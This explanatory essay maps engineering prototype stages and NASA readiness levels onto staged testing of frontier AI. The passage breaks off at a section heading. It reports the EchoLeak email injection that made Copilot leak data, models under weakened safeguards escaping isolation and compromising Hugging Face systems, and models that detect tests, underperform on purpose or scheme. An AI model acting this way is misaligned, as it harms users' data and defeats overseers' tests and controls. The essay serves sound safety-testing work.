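# Proof-of-Principle and Working Prototypes as a Model for Staged Testing of Frontier AI Systems

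## What engineers learn from different kinds of prototype

A prototype is an early build of a product that people test before they commit to the design. Engineers usually make several in one project and learn different things from each. A crude build may be enough to show that an idea can work, but showing that the final product will work takes a build very close to it. Companies that develop frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, also test a series of builds before release, from small training runs to the system they mean to ship. The engineers' distinction can be applied by analogy to ask what a test of each build can show, though it is not an established standard in AI testing.

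A proof-of-principle prototype lets engineers verify some key functions of a design but lacks the others. A functional prototype captures the function and appearance of the design, though it may differ from the final product in scale or in how it is made. A working prototype has all or nearly all the functions of the final product.

A small battery-powered sensor that measures the temperature in a cold store and reports it by radio might go through three prototypes. Its designers start with a breadboard, a plastic block that connects electronic parts without solder. They plug in the temperature chip, wire it to a laptop and warm the chip with a finger. If the reading rises, the principle holds, and they have a proof-of-principle prototype with no radio, battery or case. Next they order a handful of printed circuit boards, solder the parts on by hand and fit each board into a 3D-printed case.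 This functional prototype looks and works like the intended sensor. The working prototype comes last, with a board from the factory's own line, the final software and the moulded case that customers will get.

### The same words in different trades

Other fields divide the series of prototypes differently. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, lists five basic categories. One of them, the proof-of-principle prototype, tests some aspect of a design without trying to match the final look, materials or manufacturing process. DSIAC's *The Importance of Early Prototyping in Defense Research, Engineering, Acquisition, and Sustainment* repeats a much looser definition from the Pentagon's training university, under which a prototype can be anything from a breadboard to a production-ready model. Software developers mostly speak of alpha and beta versions instead. Usage varies even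 within one agency. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering handbook, complains that "everyone knows what a breadboard is, but not everyone has the same definition".

NASA's remedy was to define the terms in *NPR 7123.1D*, its systems engineering requirements. A breadboard is a low-fidelity unit that demonstrates function only and is not expected to give definitive information about operational performance. A brassboard is a medium-fidelity unit that uses as much of the final product as possible and can run in simulated operating conditions. A prototype unit, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "prototype", demonstrates form, fit and function at a scale representative of the final product. An engineering unit resembles the final product as closely as possible, and may become the final product if its builders have kept proper records of its parts and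 handling. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) describes the physical differences: a breadboard can lie flat on a lab table, a brassboard has roughly the right shape, and an engineering unit has the exact shape as far as anyone knows it when the unit is built.

A representative prototype can be smaller than the final system. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* gives the example of a proposed six-metre space telescope with a mirror made of separate petals, which must work at 30 kelvin (about −243 °C). Engineers made one-metre mirrors from several materials, each mirror standing for one petal, tested them at that temperature and extrapolated the results to the full mirror. Without their model of how performance changes with size, the results would have applied only to one-metre mirrors.

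### Material, process and verification

A prototype usually differs from its product in what it is made of, how people make it and how they check it.

A prototype's materials differ from the final product's because the final ones may be expensive, slow to obtain or still under development. The production sensor will use tiny surface-mounted chips, which do not fit a breadboard, so the designers begin with larger versions that have legs. The manufacturing process differs because mass-production tools are too expensive for five units. A moulded plastic case needs a costly steel mould, whereas a 3D printer can make a case of the same shape without one. The printed case has different walls, which may let in moisture where the moulded one would not.

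The difference in verification is the easiest to overlook. Designers inspect each prototype board individually and repair any bad solder joints. In the factory, a test fixture checks the boards or inspectors examine a sample from each batch, so no board gets the same individual attention. Prototypes may also be exempt from requirements that the product must meet, such as a limit on radio interference. Uncommon faults are also easy to miss in a small number of prototypes. Suppose the factory process leaves a fault in one board in a hundred. Five boards would all pass with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, so five passes are almost no evidence that the fault rate is lower. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a hundred, the designers would need about 300 boards in a row without a failure.

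Two errors follow from these differences. One is a false failure, in which the prototype fails although the design is sound. Markus, in an encyclopedia entry on breadboarding, limits standard breadboards to relatively simple circuits at audio or low radio frequencies. One reason for the frequency limit is that neighbouring rows of contacts act as a small unwanted capacitor, of perhaps two picofarads. A capacitance C resists an alternating current of frequency f with a reactance of 1/(2πfC). At one kilohertz, in the audio range, the reactance is about 80 million ohms, and the stray path has almost no effect. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for small wireless devices, it is about 33 ohms, and much of the signal leaks away. Designers who tested the sensor's radio stage on a breadboard would see it fail and might discard a good circuit.

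The other error is a false pass, in which the prototype works but the product does not. For example, a hand-built sensor in its printed case might send readings across the office for a month. The factory version is then installed in a steel-walled cold store, where the battery delivers less current and the walls block the radio, so no readings get through. The test was valid for the prototype, but the engineers were wrong to assume that its result would hold for a different device in a different place.

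Early in a project, a false failure can lead engineers to abandon a good idea, while a false pass usually just wastes some work, because later builds will probably expose the problem. Just before release, a false pass becomes the more serious error, since there is no later build to expose the problem before the product reaches the customer. This is a large part of why engineers make late prototypes so much like the product, despite the expense.

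### The readiness scale

NASA staff developed a scale for this progression in the 1970s and 1980s, and defence departments and other space agencies later adopted it. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from 1 to 9, and each combines a kind of build with a kind of test setting. NASA distinguishes three main settings. A laboratory environment does not reproduce the conditions of use. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that put the most stress on the new technology. The operational environment is where the product will be used. For the sensor, these would be the workbench, a freezer lined with steel and the customer's cold store.

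The last column of the table follows terrain relative navigation up the scale, using dates from Beauchamp and Frerking. As a spacecraft descends, this technology compares pictures of the ground with a map made from orbit to work out where the spacecraft is about to land.

| Level | What engineers have in hand | Test setting | Mars landing navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published basic principles | None | 1989: a study of pinpoint landing |
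| 2 | A concept and a speculative use | None | 2004: a concept with performance goals |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | Laboratory | 2005: matching of descent pictures to orbital pictures |
| 4 | A breadboard or component with the basic function | Laboratory | 2007: algorithms run afterwards on data from a rocket flight |
| 5 | A brassboard or realistic component | Relevant | 2013: a real-time system on prototype computing hardware |
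| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype of the system or subsystem | Relevant | 2015: real-time tests on a crewed helicopter |
| 7 | A high-fidelity prototype or engineering unit | Operational | 2015: two guided landings of a test rocket |
| 8 | The final product in its final configuration | Qualification tests for the intended conditions | 2020: completed flight system and final tests |
| 9 | The final product in service | Operational | 2021: the landing on Mars |

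The test setting changes from laboratory to relevant between levels 4 and 5, and from relevant to operational between 6 and 7. At level 8, testing returns to the ground, where engineers simulate flight conditions with some margin added. In practice the levels are less distinct than the table suggests. The team reached the 2013 milestone through laboratory tests, scaling the results up to Mars distances, and the 2015 test rocket landed on Earth, although NASA defines the operational environment of space equipment as space or a planetary environment. Someone has to judge whether a substitute is close enough to the real environment, because the scale doesn't settle that.

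Level 6 matters most for decisions. NASA recommends that a new technology reach it before the preliminary design review, the meeting at which a project shows that its basic design is sound. Once it does, NASA considers the risk about the same as for any new design that follows standard engineering practice. Most projects then skip level 7, the trial in space, and go straight to qualifying the final product. Projects add the trial only where it is critical to reducing the risk.

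To avoid overrating a system, engineers also rank it no higher than its least mature new element. A component tested in isolation can reach level 5 at most. Beauchamp and Frerking allow a system to reach level 6 without being tested as a whole only if all its new parts have reached level 5, the connections between them are standard engineering, and analysis shows no new behaviour when the parts work together. Otherwise, engineers must assemble the system and test it.

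The second rule covers old equipment in a new role. If both its operating environment and the system it belongs to have changed, NASA drops it to level 5, at least until further analysis or tests, no matter how many missions it has flown. In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX is the notorious example of a proven design that ran into trouble after being reworked.

NASA did not find the readiness scale a good fit for software. Beauchamp and Frerking report that the agency removed software levels from its guide because they were not standard among software engineers. Some of the vocabulary does carry over to AI. In NASA's *Glossary*, a software breadboard demonstrates function without regard to the platform on which the finished program will run. But the levels from 1 to 9 are meant for hardware, and assigning one to an AI model would suggest more precision than anyone has justified.

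### A unit to break and a unit to fly

The surest way for engineers to learn before a launch how much stress the equipment can take is to test it beyond the conditions they expect in flight. If they have enough money, they build a dedicated qualification unit to the flight design, then shake, heat and chill it, sometimes until it breaks. NASA never uses that unit in service. The flight unit is built separately and goes through gentler acceptance tests, which look for faults in that particular copy.

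When cost or schedule rules out a second unit, engineers test and fly the same one, called a protoflight unit. It gets the full acceptance tests but only a limited set of the qualification tests, because every hard test uses up some of its working life. A manufacturer with ten thousand sensors to sell can freeze twenty of them until they fail, but the builder of a single sensor for a single spacecraft has to be more careful. Testing a separate qualification unit shows engineers where the design breaks, though they must then trust that the flight unit is the same. They don't need that trust with a protoflight unit, because they fly the unit they tested, but they learn less about its limits and lifetime.

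### The price of starting too early

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has tried for decades to show what happens when programmes commit to a product before its technology is ready. Its guide to readiness assessment compares four cases. The Comanche helicopter began development with key technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101 per cent. An anti-armour weapon began at levels 2 and 3, and its costs grew by 88 per cent. A Hughes satellite, with its new solar array at level 6, and a Jaguar car, with its new controls at level 8, had no cost growth or delay.

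Four cases prove little, and these are not well matched. The two that went wrong were weapons programmes, while those that went well were a satellite and a car from commercial manufacturers. GAO also warns that changes in scope, funding and pace contributed to the Comanche's rising cost. Larger samples are better evidence. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* report of March 2006 covered 52 weapon programmes. Those that began with immature technologies had seen research and development costs grow by 34.9 per cent on average, and those that began with mature technologies did better. This correlation may not be causal, because the most ambitious programmes are also the most likely to need technology that does not exist yet.

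A high rating does not guarantee that a programme will go smoothly either. In a separate comparison of eight defence programmes, six had declared their technologies mature but still had significant delays and cost overruns. Optimism among the people doing the rating may be part of the problem. GAO describes it as pervasive in acquisition programmes, where managers need to promise performance to win funding and contractors want the contract. Ratings also go out of date. The experts GAO consulted said a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

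Despite these lessons, many US defence programmes still start with immature technologies. GAO's 2007 *Defense Acquisitions* reported that only 16 per cent of systems had fully mature technologies when development began. In its 2026 assessment, GAO reported that almost half the programmes on a fast-track route, meant to deliver prototypes or usable equipment within five years, had entered it with immature technologies.

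### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is built around a neural network, a fixed arrangement of calculations that contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next.

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more probable. The error at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct token. The error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. After trillions of tokens the network has learned a great deal, but it still only continues text and will not reliably answer a question or decline a request.

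Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks and reinforces the attempts that score well. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly. Much of a model's manner comes from this stage, including its tendency to refuse some requests.

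Throughout both stages, the developer saves many copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Two checkpoints from the same project can behave quite differently, so a test result for one may not hold for another.

Users never interact with a bare checkpoint. When somebody types a question, the company's software first adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that most users do not see. If the task calls for action, software around the model, called a scaffold, lets it use tools and act over many steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Safeguards are measures that limit harm. Refusal training changes the model's weights, while classifiers (separate programs, often smaller models, that screen requests and answers), access limits and monitoring work outside them.

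The serving software runs all this on the company's computers. It spreads the calculation over many chips, handles many users at once and picks each token from the probabilities the network returns. To save money, it may also store the weights with fewer digits. A change or bug in this software can alter the answers even though the weights stay the same. The amount of compute per answer, which limits how long the model may work on a problem before it replies, can also alter them. The weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards, compute per answer and serving software together make up the configuration of a deployed system, and leaving one of them out of a test means testing a somewhat different system from the one people will use.

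## Matching each kind of prototype to a stage of AI testing

Developers often test a system with parts of its configuration missing. Early in a project, this is because the parts do not exist yet. For example, a model halfway through pretraining has no refusal training and no product around it. Later, testers leave parts out on purpose to see what the model can do without them. The engineers' three kinds of prototype can help sort these stand-ins for the product by how much of it they contain.

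The proof-of-principle prototypes are small training runs, partial checkpoints (saved before training is complete) and helpful-only models. The developer trains a helpful-only model to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, so that testers can measure what it can do. The functional prototype is a post-trained model with tools and safeguards, running in a test environment. The working prototype is the release candidate, the checkpoint and configuration the developer intends to ship unless testing turns up a reason not to. The developer then gives the product itself to a few real users in a limited release.

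The last column of the table lists the gate for each test. A gate is a decision point that a system may pass only once specified test results are available.

| Test object | Question it can answer | Conclusion it permits | Conclusion it does not permit | Gate it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training runs and partial checkpoints | Does the training recipe work, and which abilities are appearing? | The product may have this ability, so prepare for it | The product will lack an ability that has not appeared | Continuing or enlarging the training run |
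| Helpful-only model | What can the model do when nothing makes it refuse? | The model can do at least this much | Users of the product will, or will not, get the same help | Choosing how strong the safeguards must be |
| Post-trained model with tools and safeguards, in a test environment | How does the system behave when it can act, and do its parts work together? | This assembly behaves acceptably in these tests | It will behave the same way with real users, data and tools | Internal deployment, meaning staff use for purposes other than testing |
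| Release candidate in its production configuration | Does the system that is about to ship meet the release criteria? | This configuration passed, within the margin of error of the tests | Rare failures are absent, or the next version is safe too | Release |
| Limited release | What happens when real people use it? | Failures among these users are about this common | The wider public, including determined attackers, will have the same experience | Wider access |

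Evidence gets better towards the bottom of the table, but it arrives later. A developer who finds a problem in a small run can still change the training data, while one who finds it in the release candidate can add a safeguard, delay the launch or start again. This trade-off is the main reason to test at every stage.

If the analogy with hardware is sound, it should also predict where AI tests mislead people. Five predictions follow from it.

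### An ability that appears early is a warning

If an unfinished model can do something dangerous, its developer should expect the finished one to be able to do it too, but a failure by the unfinished model is very weak evidence that the finished one will fail too.

One good result is enough to demonstrate an ability, but a failure can have many causes. The model may have had too little training, or it may still lack the post-training it needs to follow the question. The task may need a tool that nobody connected. The testers may also have done too little elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, compute or further training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says that a benchmark may be uninformative on an early-stage model before fine-tuning and that it is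 difficult to extrapolate final abilities from early snapshots.

When an early checkpoint is tested for an ability, a success can be much stronger evidence about the finished model than a failure. Suppose a developer thinks the finished model is equally likely to have or lack the ability. The checkpoint shows it in 30 per cent of the cases where the finished model will have it, and appears to show it in 2 per cent of the cases where the finished model will not, perhaps because the answers leaked into the training data. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability that the finished model will have the ability from 50 per cent to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 94 per cent. A failure lowers it only to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.98), or about 42 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever early models often lack abilities that they will later gain and seldom show ones that they will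 later lose.

Testers can learn more from a failed test by splitting the task into steps and giving partial credit. A model that completes six of the ten steps of a simulated break-in is more worrying than one that completes none, even though both fail the task. The Frontier Model Forum also advises investigating unexpectedly low scores, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

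OpenAI reported an early warning of this kind in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, further tests had confirmed that the model reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. One confirmed warning is weak evidence for a general rule, though, because companies have less reason to announce warnings that later tests don't confirm.

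### A safety result belongs to one configuration

A successful capability test shows that a model can do a task with a particular set of tools and amount of compute. Giving the model more tools or more compute will not usually make that untrue. A safety test is meant to show that a harm does not occur, or occurs rarely, and any part of the configuration may be preventing it. If the developer later removes that part, the result no longer applies. Adding a part can also invalidate the result, because it may create a new way for harm to occur.

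*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the risks of AI agents, cites a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking anything. Testers who tried the underlying model in a plain chat window could not have found this flaw, because the model had no access to a mailbox or company data there.

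The prediction also applies to bad results. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October 2026 post, OpenAI says its research settings differ from its customers', partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. Misbehaviour in a research setting is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish how the product will behave.

Taken literally, the prediction would make testing pointless, because developers constantly change their systems and no two conversations are alike. In a workable version, a test result applies to the deployed system if the test object is representative, meaning that it matches that system in every respect that could change the result. Someone has to argue that it does. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such argument, in which a developer may judge a new model acceptable if it has similar safeguards to an older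 model that those safeguards made safe, and is about as capable.

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, set a demanding standard for testing the measures that constrain a model, such as monitoring and access limits. They want evidence that the people attacking the measures in the test were at least as good at it as a misaligned model (one with goals its makers did not intend) could be, and that the measures will work at least as well in the real world as in the test. Evidence of real-world performance will be harder to provide before release, because nobody has yet seen the measures in ordinary use.

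### Where prototype and product will differ

A hardware prototype differs from the final product in material, process and verification. Most of the mismatches that spoil AI tests should fall into the same three categories.

The material of an AI system is its weights, including any changes made by post-training. A partial checkpoint and a helpful-only model both differ in material from the product, even when all three come from the same pretraining run.

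A deployed system's process for making answers consists of the serving software and the compute used for each answer. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, a tester who lets it try once will almost certainly record a failure. A user who has the compute for a hundred independent attempts, and can recognise a correct answer, will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A laboratory can also use more compute than its customers do. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Few customers will ever run anything that large, so in such cases the laboratory set-up can do more than the product, which is rare for a prototype.

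Verification covers the test conditions and the graders. Test conditions have caused problems in medicine. Hospitals widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, but Qi and colleagues cite independent evaluations in which it performed much worse than expected. They attribute this to a shift in the data. Tests of agents can have the same problem, since they often use invented emails, websites and documents.

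Grading errors are less visible. Language models now do much of the grading, and Qi and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can mislead them even when the agent's action was unsafe. When the behaviour is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one task out of a thousand, and the grader catches 70 per cent of the violations but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless cases. In 100,000 tasks it will correctly flag 70 violations and wrongly flag 999 other cases, for an apparent rate of 1.07 per cent, more than ten times the true one. If the true rate then doubles, the apparent rate rises only to 1.14 per cent, and the testers may not notice. Qi and colleagues recommend fixed, rule-based checks for hard rules and model graders for softer judgements.

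The three headings are so broad that almost any failure could be placed under one of them after the fact, so this is the hardest of the five predictions to refute. It is useful only if testers list the differences they know of under each heading before a test. Even then, testers could miss a rare fault by chance.

### Retesting in proportion to the change

If a test result applies to only one configuration, any change to that configuration puts the result in doubt. Developers change prompts, tools and classifiers far more often than they could repeat a full round of tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated benchmarks take days, and that a closer assessment of a model near a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The prototype analogy suggests scaling the retesting to what the change affects, as NASA does when it lowers its rating of proven equipment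 because both the environment and the surrounding system are new.

New weights can affect any of the system's behavior, so they call for the whole set of tests. If the developer compresses the weights, every answer may change slightly, so a broad sample of the old tests makes more sense than a deep study of one risk. A new tool calls for tests of what the agent can now access and do, including sending out data that it could previously read but not send.

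But an AI system has few real partitions. In the sensor, a new battery clip cannot affect the temperature chip. In a language model, the system prompt, the user's question and the output of every tool all enter the same network as text, so one added sentence can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effect, and a sensible developer runs a quick test after every change, even one that looks harmless. Qi and colleagues propose replaying a stored set of past incidents, known attacks and artificial corner cases whenever anyone changes the model, its memory rules or the code that connects it to its tools. They also want testers to keep the random choices, tool versions and retrieved documents the same where possible, so that any difference between two runs is due to the change.

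### Capability tests and safety tests need different objects

Testers need one version of a system to measure what the model can do and another to check whether the product is safe. They have to remove everything that limits the model for the first test and leave those limits in place for the second.

A model that could solve 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks but refused nine in ten of them would score about 6 per cent. Someone who read that score as a measure of ability would think the model weak. A helpful-only version would score 60 per cent, which is a fair measure of ability but would not show how well the product refuses. The Frontier Model Forum therefore tells testers to distinguish limits of capability from refusals, and its guide leaves out methods for testing safeguards.

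The two results then have to support a single argument that the model can do a certain amount of harm without safeguards and that the safeguards prevent it. Combining them is a weak point because helpful-only training may leave a model slightly better or worse at a task than the product's training does. The first result would then describe a model with different abilities from the product. Testers can check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the scores match, the helpful-only model is probably a fair stand-in for the product's underlying ability.

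Spacecraft builders similarly separate the qualification unit from the flight unit. Qi and colleagues recommend dividing safety testing too, with one sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to test whether an agent attempts unsafe actions by itself, and another to test whether an attacker can lead it to bypass the software that enforces the rules.

### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike hardware, software can be copied exactly. NASA's engineers have to trust that the flight unit matches the one they put through vibration and cold tests, but AI testers can use the same weights that will ship, and can run thousands of copies at once without wearing any out. At the last stage before release, the prototype can therefore be identical to the product, so testers don't have to account for faults introduced during manufacture. This also changes what a sample shows. Testing 300 sensor boards can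 reveal manufacturing errors that affect only some of them, whereas any fault in a model is in every copy, so 300 conversations test the same model in 300 situations.

None of this helps before the final checkpoint exists, because training, unlike copying, may not produce the same model twice. In *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020), an early attempt to adapt NASA's scale, Alexander Lavin points to the massive effect that random seeds have on some models trained by trial and error. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can produce models of different quality. A small run differs even more from the full-size one. The hardware analogy therefore works better for the early stages in the table than for the release candidate.

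The analogy also fails in a more dangerous way. Hardware engineers can usually leave the strictest gates until late in the project because an unfinished sensor on a workbench can hardly hurt anyone, but an AI model may be able to do harm before it is finished, particularly when testers have weakened its safeguards to measure its ability. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

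Developers therefore need gates at the start of a stage as well as at the end. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. NASA's scale has no comparable requirement because it measures whether a technology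 is ready for use, on the assumption that engineers can work on it safely.

Lastly, a model can detect that it is being tested. A temperature chip gives the same reading in the laboratory as in a cold store at the same temperature, because it has no information about why anyone is measuring. A language model's input, however, may contain clues that it is in a test, such as an artificial-looking company or a suspiciously tempting password. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test produces a false pass even though the weights, tools and safeguards all match the product. Volkswagen diesel cars similarly ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. People had written that deception into the software, where investigators could find it. A language model can treat tests differently without anyone programming it to, and its weights are much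 harder to read than software.

A representative test therefore has to match the model's situation, as engineers would expect, and also what the model can infer about that situation.

### How published plans arrange the stages

Several organisations and research groups have published staged plans. The plans broadly agree, but this is weak evidence that the stages are right, since most drew on the same traditions in spaceflight, defence and software. Their differences are more useful because they point to things the stage table leaves out.

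*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2021) offers the most similar framework, redefining NASA's levels for machine learning. Level 0 is for ideas and research plans, and at level 1 members of the research team review early experiments for scientific rigour. Level 2 is explicitly a proof of principle, which developers build in simulated environments, or with simulated data, that closely match real conditions. Their goals at this level concern the model, not yet the product. Lavin's 2020 version also kept NASA's rule that a system is only as ready as its least mature part.

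That rule suits frontier models well, since a product with an untested classifier has not been fully tested, however thoroughly its model has been. The level 2 requirement for realistic conditions suits them less well, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the uses that millions of people will find for it. While a team building a program to inspect bottles knows what its camera will see, this developer has no single set of real conditions to imitate.

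Other plans arrange the stages by how much freedom the system gets. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for companies that use AI agents, has five levels. At level 0, the agent works only in a sandbox. At level 1 it may only retrieve and summarise information, at level 2 it may prepare actions for a person to approve, and at level 3 it may take limited actions itself. At level 4, it carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring. The model could stay the same throughout. Plans of this kind address how much the customer should let a finished product do, which the stage table does not cover.

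Qi and colleagues combine both ideas in a six-step pipeline for agents. Developers first replay known failures, then run simulations, then let the agent use tools in a sandbox while testers attack it. Next, the agent runs in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but the software blocks its actions. Developers then release the agent gradually, with fast rollback, and finally monitor it continuously. Shadow mode fills a gap between the release candidate and the limited release, because it replaces invented inputs with real ones at little risk. However, a blocked action gets no real response, so testers can see the first email the agent would have sent but not what it would have done with the reply.

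Qi and colleagues also set numerical limits for their gates. For safety-critical uses, they suggest a catastrophic failure rate below 0.1 per cent on a set of high-risk scenarios. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit, by the same calculation as for the sensor's circuit boards. That confidence applies only to the mix of scenarios tested, so 3,000 clean runs could give no useful assurance if the set leaves out the most dangerous situation.

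The stage table needs a path back to earlier stages, because it currently shows systems only moving forward. Military practice supplies one. US defence agencies distinguish developmental testing, in a controlled environment, from operational testing under realistic conditions, and Pistillo and Stix apply the same order to AI models. Operational testing would begin with low-stakes tasks that use unclassified information, such as document automation, and only later move on to anything more sensitive. If a monitor flags a suspicious output, testers would save the conversation up to that point, take it back to the developmental stage and run thousands of simulations of what the model might have done next.

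Pistillo and Stix also propose that agencies write down acceptable failure rates before testing starts, which would make it harder to excuse a bad result later. They concede that the science is not yet good enough to set a precise threshold for scheming, their term for when a model pursues its own goals while hiding those goals or its true abilities, so the rates would only identify what is clearly intolerable.

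The Frontier Model Forum adds that the right time for a test depends on the risk. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious problem only when many people have access, so developers can assess it close to release. Some abilities matter earlier because an autonomous model might do something unexpected in the laboratory, a deceptive one might undermine the tests, and a spy might steal the weights of a model valuable to a hostile state. The stage table shows which object to test, but a developer also has to decide which risks to test for before the better object is available.

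The Forum is also less strict about order. When early indicators suggest little risk, it accepts that developers may give trusted partners access or allow limited use while testing continues. That is reasonable for harms that build up gradually and leave time to withdraw the model. The approach does much less against sudden, severe harm, as the Forum says of deployments that a developer can quickly modify.

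*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out a plan with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research stage would cover most of the first three rows of the stage table. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage, and the main protections change between stages. In research, the company relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not trust the model's training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company relies on the model's trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring instead of isolation. External deployment adds investigations after the fact.

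This treats internal deployment as a test in its own right, which the stage table does not. Before internal deployment begins, OpenAI replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model tends to behave, and it sets up the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse exactly as they will be for the public. Staff use can then test those safeguards as well as the model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

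## Testing capabilities on small runs, early checkpoints and models without refusals

OpenAI found those failures in a model that its staff were already using. Capability testing begins earlier, before the full-size model exists. The developer trains a series of small models and uses them to predict how the full-size one will perform. During the full-size run, testers test checkpoints of the partly trained model to see whether the prediction is holding. The developer then makes a helpful-only version, which is trained without refusals. Testers elicit its best performance and compare the score with a threshold the developer set in advance.

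In practice the steps overlap, and testers may repeat the last three for several checkpoints. A low score from an unfinished model is weak evidence about the product, so testers also have to estimate how much higher the finished system could score.

### Forecasting from small training runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates the compute spent on training to the result. Developers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The result is usually the loss, which is the −log p error averaged over text that the model has not seen. A common form is

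L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

where C is the compute and L the loss. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The other two constants describe the removable part: a sets its size and b how fast it shrinks.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute, and their losses are 3.4, 2.6 and 2.2 (invented figures). The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. The second drop was half the first, so each hundredfold increase halves the removable part of the loss. Therefore 100^(−b) = 0.5, and b ≈ 0.15. The first drop of 0.8 was half the removable part, so a = 1.6 and c = 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8. For a run of a million units, the forecast loss is 1.6 × 1,000,000^(−0.15) + 1.8, or about 2.0. In practice, forecasters use more than three runs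 and choose the curve that fits them best.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If poor settings had left the third model with a loss of 2.25 instead of 2.2, the same arithmetic would give a forecast of 2.10, so the error would have doubled.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that poor settings are a common problem in small runs. Developers choose these settings before each run. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters (weights). The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see a law, but it gave weak forecasts, and they needed 256 for accurate ones.

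Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations of settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one good combination about 28 per cent of the time at the smaller size and 73 per cent at the larger. A developer who sees no trend in small runs may have tuned them badly. The researchers warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the tuning is good.

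OpenAI made this kind of forecast well known in 2023 with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The company fitted the formula above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of this second forecast and sorted the rest by difficulty. It acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

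### Why task scores are harder to forecast than loss

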